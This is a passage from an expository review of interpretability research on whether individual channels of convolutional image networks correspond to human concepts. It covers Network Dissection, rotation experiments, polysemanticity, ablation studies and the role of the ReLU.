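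Repeating the training from different random weights gave similar counts. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the count significantly, even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets a network rotate its channels more easily during training.

The researchers gave one version of AlexNet the global average pooling head that CAM requires and tripled its last convolutional layer to 768 channels. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original, and many more unique detectors appeared. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few more. Because the head and the width changed together, we can't conclude from this comparison that pooling makes channels more readable.

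### Rotating the channels

Single channels might match concepts only because almost any weighted combination of channels would match some concept. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random change of basis to the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on places.

Bau and colleagues drew a random rotation $Q$ of the 256-dimensional activation space and replaced the activations $f(x)$ at every position with $Qf(x)$. Each new channel is a mixture of all 256 old ones, with weights typically about 1/16 in size. As with any change of basis, adjusting the head to match keeps the class scores and the Grad-CAM heatmaps the same. They then ran Network Dissection on the new channels.

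The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations toward the full $Q$ also reduced the number, and larger rotations reduced it more. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place and ten times on one trained on ImageNet. The number fell in both networks, and it fell more in the one trained on places, which started with more detectors.

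They also checked whether a network could learn from rotated channels as easily as from the original ones. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained its fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original channels and 51.7% with rotated ones. So although the original channels are much easier for people to interpret, they give the network almost no advantage in accuracy.

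If every direction were as easy to interpret as a channel, rotation would have changed which concepts the channels matched but not how many. The experiment also shows how many matches could be accidental. With 1,197 concepts and a lenient cut-off, some channels will match one by luck or because they respond to something generic. The rotated layer had the same number of channels and was tested against the same concepts with the same cut-off, but it produced only a fifth as many unique detectors.

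However, the comparison is with typical directions, so it doesn't show that channels are the most readable directions available. It also doesn't show that a channel's best label describes it well, or explain why training favours the original axes, although the ReLU is an obvious possible cause.

### Why random directions had looked equally meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Using several methods of analysing units, they found no distinction between individual units in high layers and random linear combinations of those units. They suggested that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual units.

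The two results are compatible if the tests measure different things. Researchers often analyse a channel by looking for what the few images that activate it most have in common. Network Dissection measures how well the regions above the threshold match one labelled concept across the whole dataset. Its score falls when the channel misses the concept or responds to something else, and neither error is visible in the top few images.

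Zhou and colleagues compared the best single channels for five concepts with the best directions from a random rotation. For "head", the top images of a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the single channel's. Images at the extreme end of any direction have similar activations in the network, so they probably tend to look alike too.

This weakens the original evidence for the channel premise, which came mostly from each channel's strongest activations. If the top images for random mixtures of channels can also look coherent, then coherent top images don't show that a channel is special. The rotation experiment is better evidence because it applies the same measurement to single channels and mixtures.

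### What a label depends on

The label set can hide good matches. Zhou and colleagues point out that their method can't identify a channel for a concept that Broden lacks, such as the corner of a room. It may also reject a channel that detects something more specific than the labels. For example, a channel that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would get a low IoU for "chair". The method would also miss a concept shared by a group of channels.

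The method can also assign a misleading label. It labeled one channel in the fourth layer "crosswalk", but people had described the channel as responding to horizontal lines. Both descriptions fit the top images, but only the second suggests that the channel would respond to a house with wooden siding. The reference outlines in the 2020 version also contain errors. The segmentation network that supplied them had a mean IoU of only 23.4% for objects on its own task, so some low scores may come from inaccurate outlines rather than from channels that match concepts poorly.

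Bau and colleagues respond to doubts about the cut-off by saying that moving it changes the number of detectors but leaves the order of the networks stable. This is a good defence of the comparisons between networks, but it doesn't establish what share of channels are detectors, because that share depends directly on the cut-off.

The reliance on strong activations matters more for heatmaps. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of activations above the threshold from 0.25% to 4%, more channels got labels for generic colours and textures. One channel that matched paintings at 0.5% and another that matched horses both matched the colour brown best at looser thresholds. Zhou and colleagues chose the strict threshold to show what distinguishes one channel from another.

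This is reasonable for describing channels, but a Grad-CAM heatmap also includes the 99.5% of activations that Network Dissection ignores. If the horse channel had a large positive weight for some class, it could brighten a brown sofa as well as a horse, and the label "horse" would not explain the bright sofa.

The way channels change during retraining also suggests that their labels can depend on simple visual properties. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on places, 139 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer kept their concepts. The other 117 changed, including one that switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Of the channels that changed, 47 kept a similar type of shape, 31 a similar texture, 18 similar colours and only 13 a similar type of object.

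### Do labelled channels work as detectors?

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) conclude that there are none. They recorded the activations of AlexNet units for 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, then compared several measures of selectivity. The measures gave widely different results, even for the same unit.

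The clearest example from Gale and colleagues is a unit that responds to monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs. That is a precision of 98%, above the 75% that the 2014 scene study required to call a unit an object detector. But the dataset contained 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 included only about 5% of them, and the unit's activation was zero for 72 monarch photographs. Gale and colleagues report that with a threshold low enough to include most monarchs, over 99% of the photographs above it were false alarms.

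The 99% figure largely reflects how rare monarchs are in the dataset. Suppose a detector caught 90% of the monarchs and wrongly accepted 8% of everything else. It would catch about 1,120 monarchs and accept about 57,600 other photographs, so 98% of its detections would be wrong. A measure called informedness avoids this problem by subtracting the share of other images the detector wrongly accepts from the share of the class it catches. This detector would score 0.82, the same score that Gale and colleagues report for the butterfly unit.

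Bau and colleagues' 2020 study presents a similar result as a success. One channel of their VGG-16 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although the network was never trained on airplane labels. They tested the channel on ImageNet by applying a single threshold to its highest activation in each photograph. It distinguished airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of airplanes detected and the share of other objects rejected) of 85.6%. This is an informedness of about 0.71, lower than the butterfly unit's. The two groups therefore disagree more about what counts as an "object detector" than about how selective units are.

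The butterfly unit also belongs to a fully connected layer, not a channel, so its failures are weak evidence about feature maps. Gale and colleagues' tests of "bus" channels are more relevant. They took the channels with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in two GoogLeNets and a VGG-16 and measured their responses to ImageNet photographs. Buses produced higher activations on average, but none of the three channels reached the 75% precision standard, and one had a precision of zero. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a response to a bus in the background of another class's photograph counts as an error. This may explain some of the low scores, but a channel that mainly detected buses would be unlikely to have a precision of zero for this reason alone.

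Gale and colleagues also asked people to name what AlexNet units respond to. For each unit, a separate network generated 100 pictures designed to activate it strongly. More than 300 paid volunteers looked at sets of these pictures and said whether they had an object, animal or place in common. In the last convolutional layer, the volunteers answered yes in 21.7% of cases. At least 80% of them agreed that an object was present for only 11 of the layer's 256 channels (4.3%).

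The definition of a concept can explain only part of the gap between 4.3% here and 76% in the table above. Gale and colleagues' volunteers had to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. If we count only the channels in the earlier study with valid descriptions of objects or scenes, the share falls from 76% to 53%. The remaining difference could come from the training data, since Gale and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet, or from the synthetic pictures, which probably matter a lot. Each unit in AlexNet's output layer stands for one ImageNet class by design, yet at least 80% of volunteers saw an object in the pictures for only 59.3% of these units.

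In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues also set channels to zero and measured how accurately the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four channels whose individual removal lowered this accuracy the most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered it from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the 20 most important channels lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of place fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

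The labels therefore fit the classes that the channels matter for, which would be unlikely if the labels were arbitrary. The removal experiment shows that the network uses the channel, but a channel can be essential for recognising ski resorts without responding only to snow, or to all snow. So the experiment doesn't resolve Gale and colleagues' objection about selectivity.

### Can people predict what a channel responds to?

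Some studies test whether people can predict a channel's behaviour, without using labels. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested channels of a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly.

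The ten participants in the main experiment were right 92% of the time when the examples were natural photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images designed to activate the channel, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 91% of the time with natural photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people. Participants did slightly better on channels chosen for their clear visualisations than on random ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

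These scores are high, but Borowski and colleagues designed the test to maximize performance. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations, so participants never had to judge an ordinary response, and they didn't have to name anything. The researchers noticed that easy channels seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes, while the examples for difficult channels were often diverse or matched no human concept. The researchers were often surprised that participants still chose correctly.

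*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants recruited online. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a much newer convolutional network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, others on 400 million images with captions. Larger networks might have clearer channels, because they have more room to give each feature its own.

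Participants scored about 80% on all nine networks when the examples were natural photographs. Units were no clearer in larger networks or in networks trained on more data, and participants scored lower on ConvNeXt than on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that more accurate networks were no easier to understand.

They then made the test harder for two ResNet-50 networks by keeping the same examples but taking the new photographs from less extreme parts of each unit's activation range. Scores dropped sharply even when the photographs moved only from the most extreme activations to the 99th percentile. With synthetic examples, scores fell close to chance.

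This result supports the objection that channel labels describe only the strongest activations. The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one concept at its very highest activations and to a different one below that, so Zimmermann and colleagues checked how the activations were distributed. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme responses. They conclude that people have only a limited understanding of a unit's overall behaviour, even when they can recognise the images that activate it most strongly.

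A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar images look to people. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with the human scores, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allowed. The researchers also asked 236 new participants to judge units that the program rated especially easy or hard. People found the easy units easier than random ones and the hard units harder.

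The program scored over 70 million units in 835 networks. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet, from 2014, had the highest. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Units in convolutional layers scored slightly higher than those in normalisation layers, and wider layers tended to score higher than narrow ones.

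Zimmermann and colleagues ran this test on a ResNet-50 throughout its training, and even the untrained network scored above 0.5, the guessing level, apparently because its units depended heavily on colour. A score above 0.5 therefore isn't evidence of a learned concept. The network's score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as its accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features that people easily recognise, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

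GoogLeNet came first in the prediction test, but Network Dissection ranked it below ResNet, DenseNet and VGG. The rankings can differ because Network Dissection counts how many different concepts a layer's channels match, while the prediction test averages over all units. A wide layer can match many concepts and also contain many channels that nobody can interpret. A unit can also score well in the prediction test by responding to any recognisable pattern, whether or not it appears in a list of labels.

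More recent work has moved away from raw channels. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested 377 participants on features extracted from six vision transformers with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a larger set of features. Participants described what a feature represents and predicted where it would respond in a new image. General-purpose models such as CLIP and DINOv3 were consistently harder to interpret than transformers of the same size trained on labelled images, and a model's performance on other tasks didn't predict how interpretable it was. The location task would be especially useful for testing the channels behind a heatmap, because someone who reads a channel as "snow" assumes it responds where the snow is.

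## Do concepts spread over several channels, and do channels serve several concepts?

Most concepts are spread over several channels, and many channels respond to more than one concept. A weighted combination of channels usually picks out a concept better than the best single channel, often two to four times better. When researchers inspected a sample of channels in the last layer of one ResNet, 31% responded to some unrelated things. The channel premise requires each channel to respond to only one concept and to be enough on its own to pick out that concept. Neither condition holds in general, although single channels still carry a lot of information about particular concepts and classes.

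### One channel or a combination?

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) tested whether one channel is enough to represent a concept. Fong and Vedaldi recorded how an AlexNet trained on ImageNet responded to the labelled images in Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection. For each concept and each of the five convolutional layers, they compared the best single channel with a learned combination of all the layer's channels.

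Their segmentation task was to outline the concept. They marked the positions where channel $k$ exceeded its threshold $T_k$, which only 0.5% of its activations do, and learned one weight per channel to predict

$$M_{ij} = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{1}[A^k_{ij} > T_k]\right)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the channel exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A position counts as part of the concept if $M_{ij}$ is above 1/2. A single channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. For each of 682 concepts, Fong and Vedaldi chose the weights and the best channel on one set of pictures and computed the IoU on another.

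Their classification task was to tell whether a picture contained the concept at all. Here they applied learned weights and a bias to the channels' means, as a CAM network does. This task covered 1,189 concepts. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single channel:

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
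| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a combination can always copy the best channel by ignoring the others, so it should never lose unless the training goes wrong. Fong and Vedaldi found that the training did go wrong in most of the exceptions. In segmentation, the concepts for which the combination lost either had very few example pictures, mostly between 10 and 100, or covered less than 1% of the image on average. Of the 133 concepts for which it lost in classification at layer 5, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. The decline in the segmentation column therefore doesn't mean that one channel is more often enough in late layers, since the grids are coarser there and make small objects harder to learn.

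The size of the improvement is more informative. For some colours, the combination did up to four times as well as the best channel. Fong and Vedaldi also tested the last convolutional layers of other networks. Combining channels improved average performance two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels, and five- to sixfold in AlexNets trained without human labels. This suggests that the networks trained without labels spread concepts over more channels, which fits the finding that few single channels in such networks are object detectors.

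The threshold exaggerates the improvement in segmentation because, as in Network Dissection, it limits a single channel's IoU for large concepts. A combination can join the regions marked by several channels. Combinations also clearly outperformed single channels in classification, which doesn't have this problem because it uses average activations and learns a bias even for a single channel.

Fong and Vedaldi tested how many channels a concept needs by keeping only the channels with the largest weights and retraining. In layer 5, which has 256 channels, segmentation stopped improving at about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification levelled off at about 15 channels for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept. Fewer channels might have been enough, since the largest weights don't necessarily identify the best small set.

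The best single channel also missed its concept completely in many pictures, often because no activation reached the threshold. For dogs and airplanes, the combination of channels gave usable outlines even for its low-scoring pictures, while the single channel's outlines made sense only for its high-scoring ones.

Still, the labels of single channels aren't arbitrary. Channels that matched a concept well on their own also tended to get larger positive weights in the combination. This correlation was statistically significant for 47% of concepts in layer 1 and 82% in layer 5. So a channel labelled "dog" is often one of the better dog detectors in its layer, but it carries only part of the layer's information about dogs.

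### The same comparison in newer networks

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, repeated the comparison on newer networks, using photographs of people, vehicles and animals. These are the average IoU scores for the last layer they tested in each of three convolutional networks:

| Network | All channels | 16 channels | Best single channel |
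|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

In AlexNet, 16 channels were enough for objects, but in the tests by Mikriukov and colleagues, using only 16 lowered the score by a third or more. Part of that loss may come from the method, because they describe setting the smaller weights to zero, whereas Fong and Vedaldi retrained the remaining ones. The single-channel scores are also hard to compare with those from Network Dissection, because Mikriukov and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a detection, while Network Dissection counted only the top 0.5%.

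They also found that even a combination of channels can be too simple to describe a concept. When they learned a separate set of weights for each picture, the sets for "car" formed groups for nearby and mid-distance cars. The two object detectors they tested also had a group for distant cars. A word like "car" may therefore cover several patterns that the network represents differently, and the number of channels a concept needs depends partly on how broad its name is.

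### Shared channels with related meanings

Some sharing is unavoidable, because a layer with 256 channels has too few for each of 1,189 concepts to have its own. Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each channel was the best detector for. In layer 1, about 15% of the channels were the best detector for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and about the same share were the best for at least 30 in classification.

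The average channel had to come first for 10.7 concepts in segmentation and 18.6 in classification, because there were that many concepts per channel and some channel must come first for each concept, even if none detects it well. The counts were uneven, and in most layers many channels never came first for anything, but this doesn't show that a channel that came first for 30 concepts represents all 30.

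A channel that serves several labels may also encode a single concept that the labels divide. One channel in layer 5 was good at outlining sheep, horses and cows, and it seemed to respond to the torso of a farm animal. This is arguably one concept, although the dataset has no label for it. The learned segmentation weights also overlap between labels. The weights for "dog" had a similarity of 0.81 to those for "cat" and 0.73 to those for "horse", where 1 means identical directions.

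### Channels with unrelated meanings

A channel is polysemantic only if the things it responds to are unrelated. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example, a channel in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers generated images to activate the channel strongly and got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If the channel responded to some subtle property that cats and cars share, the images should have shown that property instead.

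Olah and colleagues distinguish channels that respond to unrelated things, such as the cat-and-car channel, from channels that combine several cases of one thing. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate channels, then merges them in a later channel that responds to both. The later channel still represents one concept, but a test that only checks whether a channel's top images fall into groups would not distinguish it from the cat-and-car channel.

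The same network also contains a car detector that responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car information spreads over several channels that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that the network stores features in overlapping combinations of channels. This contradicts both parts of the premise, since no single channel in that layer suffices for cars and the dog channels also respond to cars.

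These are carefully studied examples, not a survey. After thousands of hours of looking at individual channels, Olah and colleagues believe that most channels, or in some cases other directions, are understandable. They also write that networks often contain polysemantic channels, but don't count them.

### Describing a channel with a formula

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) counted the channels that serve several concepts in the last 512-channel layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places. Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection by searching for a logical formula that combines labels with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Starting from single labels, they added one label at a time and kept the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step.

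The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label per channel to 0.099 with a formula of up to ten labels, and longer formulas brought little further improvement. Network Dissection had labelled one channel "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-label formula for that channel reached 0.17 and listed pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields. The channel evidently detected sports grounds, and "bullring" was just the closest single label.

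Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 channels with their ten-label formulas. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful channels, 50 had labels related in meaning, such as kinds of tower, and 10 detected a special case of a labelled concept. The other 28 had labels for things that look alike but seem unrelated in meaning. One channel, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", responded to vertical rails, which the dataset doesn't label.

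A program can't count polysemantic channels by comparing labels, because the rails channel would then look as mixed as the cat-and-car channel. The 31% figure avoids this error because people looked at the images, but it depends on their judgement, and a sample of 128 leaves a margin of about eight percentage points either way. They also counted a channel as polysemantic if it responded to even some unrelated concepts.

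The search could miss the best formula because it discards most candidates along the way. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search that always finds the best formula of a given length, under the usual restrictions on the formula's structure. When the labelled concepts overlapped in the images, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the older kind of search were not the best. Some of the formulas that Mu and Andreas inspected may therefore have been misleading, which could have made their estimate too high or too low.

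The formulas also describe only the top 0.5% of activations, and with an IoU of 0.099, they leave much unexplained even there. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) addresses the limited range by sorting a channel's activations into several ranges and finding formulas for each. Since heatmaps also include the weaker activations, 31% may be too low for Grad-CAM's purposes.

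### Can an index measure polysemanticity?

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to replace human judgement with a score. They applied it to the last two groups of layers (layer3 and layer4) in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most and passed them through CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. They then grouped the 50 vectors into two to five clusters, choosing the number that separated them best.

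The index combines three measurements of these clusters:

- $S$ measures how well separated the clusters are. It compares each patch's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other one.
- $Q$ measures how closely the clusters follow the class labels of the images the patches came from.
- $D$ measures how clearly each cluster matches one text description. It is the gap between the best and second-best match among 1,602 phrases, averaged over the clusters.

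Each measurement could be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compare it with 20 values from a null version of the data, in which any real structure should be gone. They subtract the null average, divide by the null standard deviation and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1. A value at chance level becomes 0.5. The index is the product

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat{S}\,\hat{Q}\,\hat{D}$$

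so a channel at chance level on all three measurements scores 0.125. The product is high only if all three are high.

A randomly chosen channel outscored a randomly chosen null case about 99% of the time in layer4 and 94% in layer3. Scores were generally higher in layer4, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth. They set no threshold score for counting a channel as polysemantic, so their results don't show what share of channels are polysemantic.

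The null comparison for $S$ has a serious problem. Gupta and Kumar create the null data by rotating all 50 vectors together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, and $S$ depends only on distances, so the rotated patches should form clusters just as well separated as the original ones. Every channel should then score close to 0.5, apart from small random differences in the clustering. Yet they report that $\hat{S}$ alone distinguished real channels from null cases perfectly in layer4, a result that the comparison they describe can't produce.

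The other two measurements don't require the clusters to be unrelated. A channel for dog faces could score well on $Q$ if its patches formed one cluster per breed, because ImageNet treats breeds as separate classes. $D$ doesn't compare one cluster's description with another's, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" could score as high as a "dog" cluster and a "car" cluster. Scores may be higher in layer4 partly because late channels respond to things that are easier to name. Gupta and Kumar's examples of high-scoring channels include textures such as fur in layer3, and dog faces and car wheels in layer4.

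The scores are also unstable. Ranking the channels by their top 40 patches instead of their top 50 gave a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking. Replacing CLIP's text encoder gave a correlation of about 0.21 for $D$. But the index did separate two channels that Gupta and Kumar show as examples. The top patches for a channel with a high score were split between column-like structures and foliage, while a channel with a lower score responded consistently to dog faces.

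Their patch experiment was meant to show that the clusters drive the channel's activation. For 10 high-scoring channels in layer4, they replaced the most strongly activating patch of an image with another patch. A patch from the same cluster increased the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range. A patch from the channel's other cluster or from an unrelated channel decreased it.

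This is good evidence that the channel distinguishes between its clusters, but it doesn't establish that the channel has two meanings. If a channel responds to both columns and foliage, a patch of either should activate it strongly. The decrease might have come from putting foliage into a picture of columns, where it doesn't fit the surroundings. A better test would be to insert patches from both clusters into neutral images and check whether each activates the channel more than unrelated patches do.

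Other recent work also describes polysemantic units as common but gives no better estimate of how common they are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. It adds that a concept useful to a model may have no human description, so some of these neurons may have a single meaning that nobody has recognised. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits each neuron's contribution among parts of the network's final attention layer and finds that the resulting pieces are still polysemantic, though less often. *DUNE* (2026) separates a unit's concepts by sorting its top activations, but it does not count how many channels are polysemantic.

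### What happens when a channel is removed?

What a channel responds to doesn't show whether the network depends on it. Two studies from 2018 tested this dependence by setting channels to zero, and their results seemed to conflict on whether selective channels matter.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each channel favours one class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average over all other classes, its class selectivity is

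$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A channel's selectivity score ranges from 0, if it is equally active for all classes, to 1, if it is active for only one. In networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it tended to do less, with a correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and damage. Morcos and colleagues conclude that a network may not need individually selective channels to perform well.

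*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports how removing single channels affected accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places, removing a channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. More than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

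The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies when every class has the same number of test images, so a drop of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points. Suppose removing one channel lowers a single class's accuracy by 36.5 points, and removing another lowers every class's accuracy by half a point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the second channel looks five times as important even though no class depends on it heavily. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing less selective channels lowered overall accuracy more, while removing more selective ones lowered the accuracy of the worst-affected class more.

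Among 365 classes, chance will always produce some large drops in accuracy, but it should also produce large gains, and Zhou and colleagues found only slight ones. The affected classes also made sense, since they were mostly places where beds or waterfalls matter. Bau and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the channels most important for recognising ski resorts. Averaging explains the CIFAR-10 result less well, because a large drop in one of ten classes would still be visible in the overall accuracy.

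Class selectivity also doesn't show whether a channel responds to a single concept. A perfect tree detector that was equally active in half of all scene classes would have a class selectivity of only about one third. One visual pattern can also help a network recognise classes that have little in common. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues removed a channel that responded to signs on a white background, and accuracy fell for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. A list of the classes that depend on this channel would make it look polysemantic, although the images that activate it share a recognisable pattern.

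Zhou and colleagues tested how far a class depends on more than one channel by repeatedly removing the channel whose loss lowered the class's accuracy most. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing the same number of channels at random made almost no difference. Choosing channels this way favors large drops, but the results still suggest that the evidence for a typical class was spread over several channels, though these were a small part of the 256-channel layer.

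A network may use a channel even if removing it barely lowers accuracy. If another channel carries the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such duplication, along with some units that mattered to most classes, others that mattered to only a few and some that didn't matter at all. Even without duplicates, removing a channel can change the class scores without affecting accuracy, because the predicted class changes only if another class then has the highest score.

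*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that duplication may explain why studies that remove units disagree. It cites one study that confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues when removing single units, but found selectivity beneficial when removing many together. In another study, removing units tuned to edge orientation did more damage than removing other units, so selectivity for a visual feature may matter even where selectivity for a class does not.

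Removal also can't show whether a network needed selective channels, because the rest of the network was trained with them in place. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an alternative, which is to penalize class selectivity during training so that the network has to learn without it. Networks trained with less selectivity were more robust to natural corruptions of their input images. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), promoting selectivity instead made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. That study also found that class-selective units matter for learning early in training, which tests on a finished network can't detect.

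## Why would training leave channels partly aligned with concepts and partly mixed?

Training favours both alignment and mixing. The ReLU acts on each channel separately, so what the network computes depends on which patterns lie along single channels, and this favours alignment. But images contain more useful patterns than a layer has channels, and letting rare patterns share channels often adds less error than ignoring some of them. Experiments on convolutional networks support the explanation for alignment fairly directly. The evidence for the explanation of mixing comes mostly from toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data. The random weights at the start of training may also cause some of the mixing.

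### The ReLU makes the channel axes special

If two channels have values of 1 and −1 before the ReLU, the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0, and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71. Rotating first turns 1 and −1 into 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so the ReLU and the rotation don't commute.

A later layer can't undo the difference. Suppose the two values are 1 and −5 instead. The ReLU again gives 1 and 0, so later layers receive the same input as in the first case. Rotating before the ReLU gives 4.24 and −2.83, which the ReLU turns into 4.24 and 0, and this output does differ from the first case's. A network that rotates its channels before the ReLU therefore computes a different function. The changes of basis in earlier sections came after the ReLU, so they did not change the class scores.

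Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, showed that the only invertible linear changes that can pass through a ReLU and be undone afterwards are those that reorder the channels and multiply them by positive numbers. They checked this on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They changed one layer's channels before the ReLU, froze everything up to that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

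The exact freedom depends on the activation function. Softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, doesn't even allow rescaling, according to *Contravariance Theory* (2026).

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and lists the channels of convolutional networks as an example. A privileged basis makes a network more likely to align what it represents with single channels, but doesn't guarantee it.

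### Changing the activation function

If the ReLU causes the alignment, removing it should make channels no more readable than their mixtures. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment on three ImageNet networks. The first was a standard ResNet-50. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU that normally follows each residual block, a group of layers whose output the network adds to its input. The third was a ConvNeXt, which has no activation function there either.

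Godfrey and colleagues found that rotation reduced the number of channels that matched a concept in the standard ResNet-50, made no difference in the modified ResNet-50, and increased the number in the ConvNeXt. Both networks without the ReLU also had far fewer such channels, whichever basis they used.

The modified ResNet-50 is the more informative comparison, because a ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in many other ways. The result also matters for Grad-CAM, because a ConvNeXt has no ReLU at the end of a block to justify reading single channels there rather than other directions.

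Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, went further and moved the privileged axes, the directions along which the activation function acts. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits and CIFAR pictures. In one, the compressed layer had 24 units, but the activation function acted along 48 other directions. Bird then swept a narrow cone through the space of activations and counted the activations inside it at each angle. After training, the activations clustered around those 48 directions rather than the units' own axes. The untrained network showed no such clusters.

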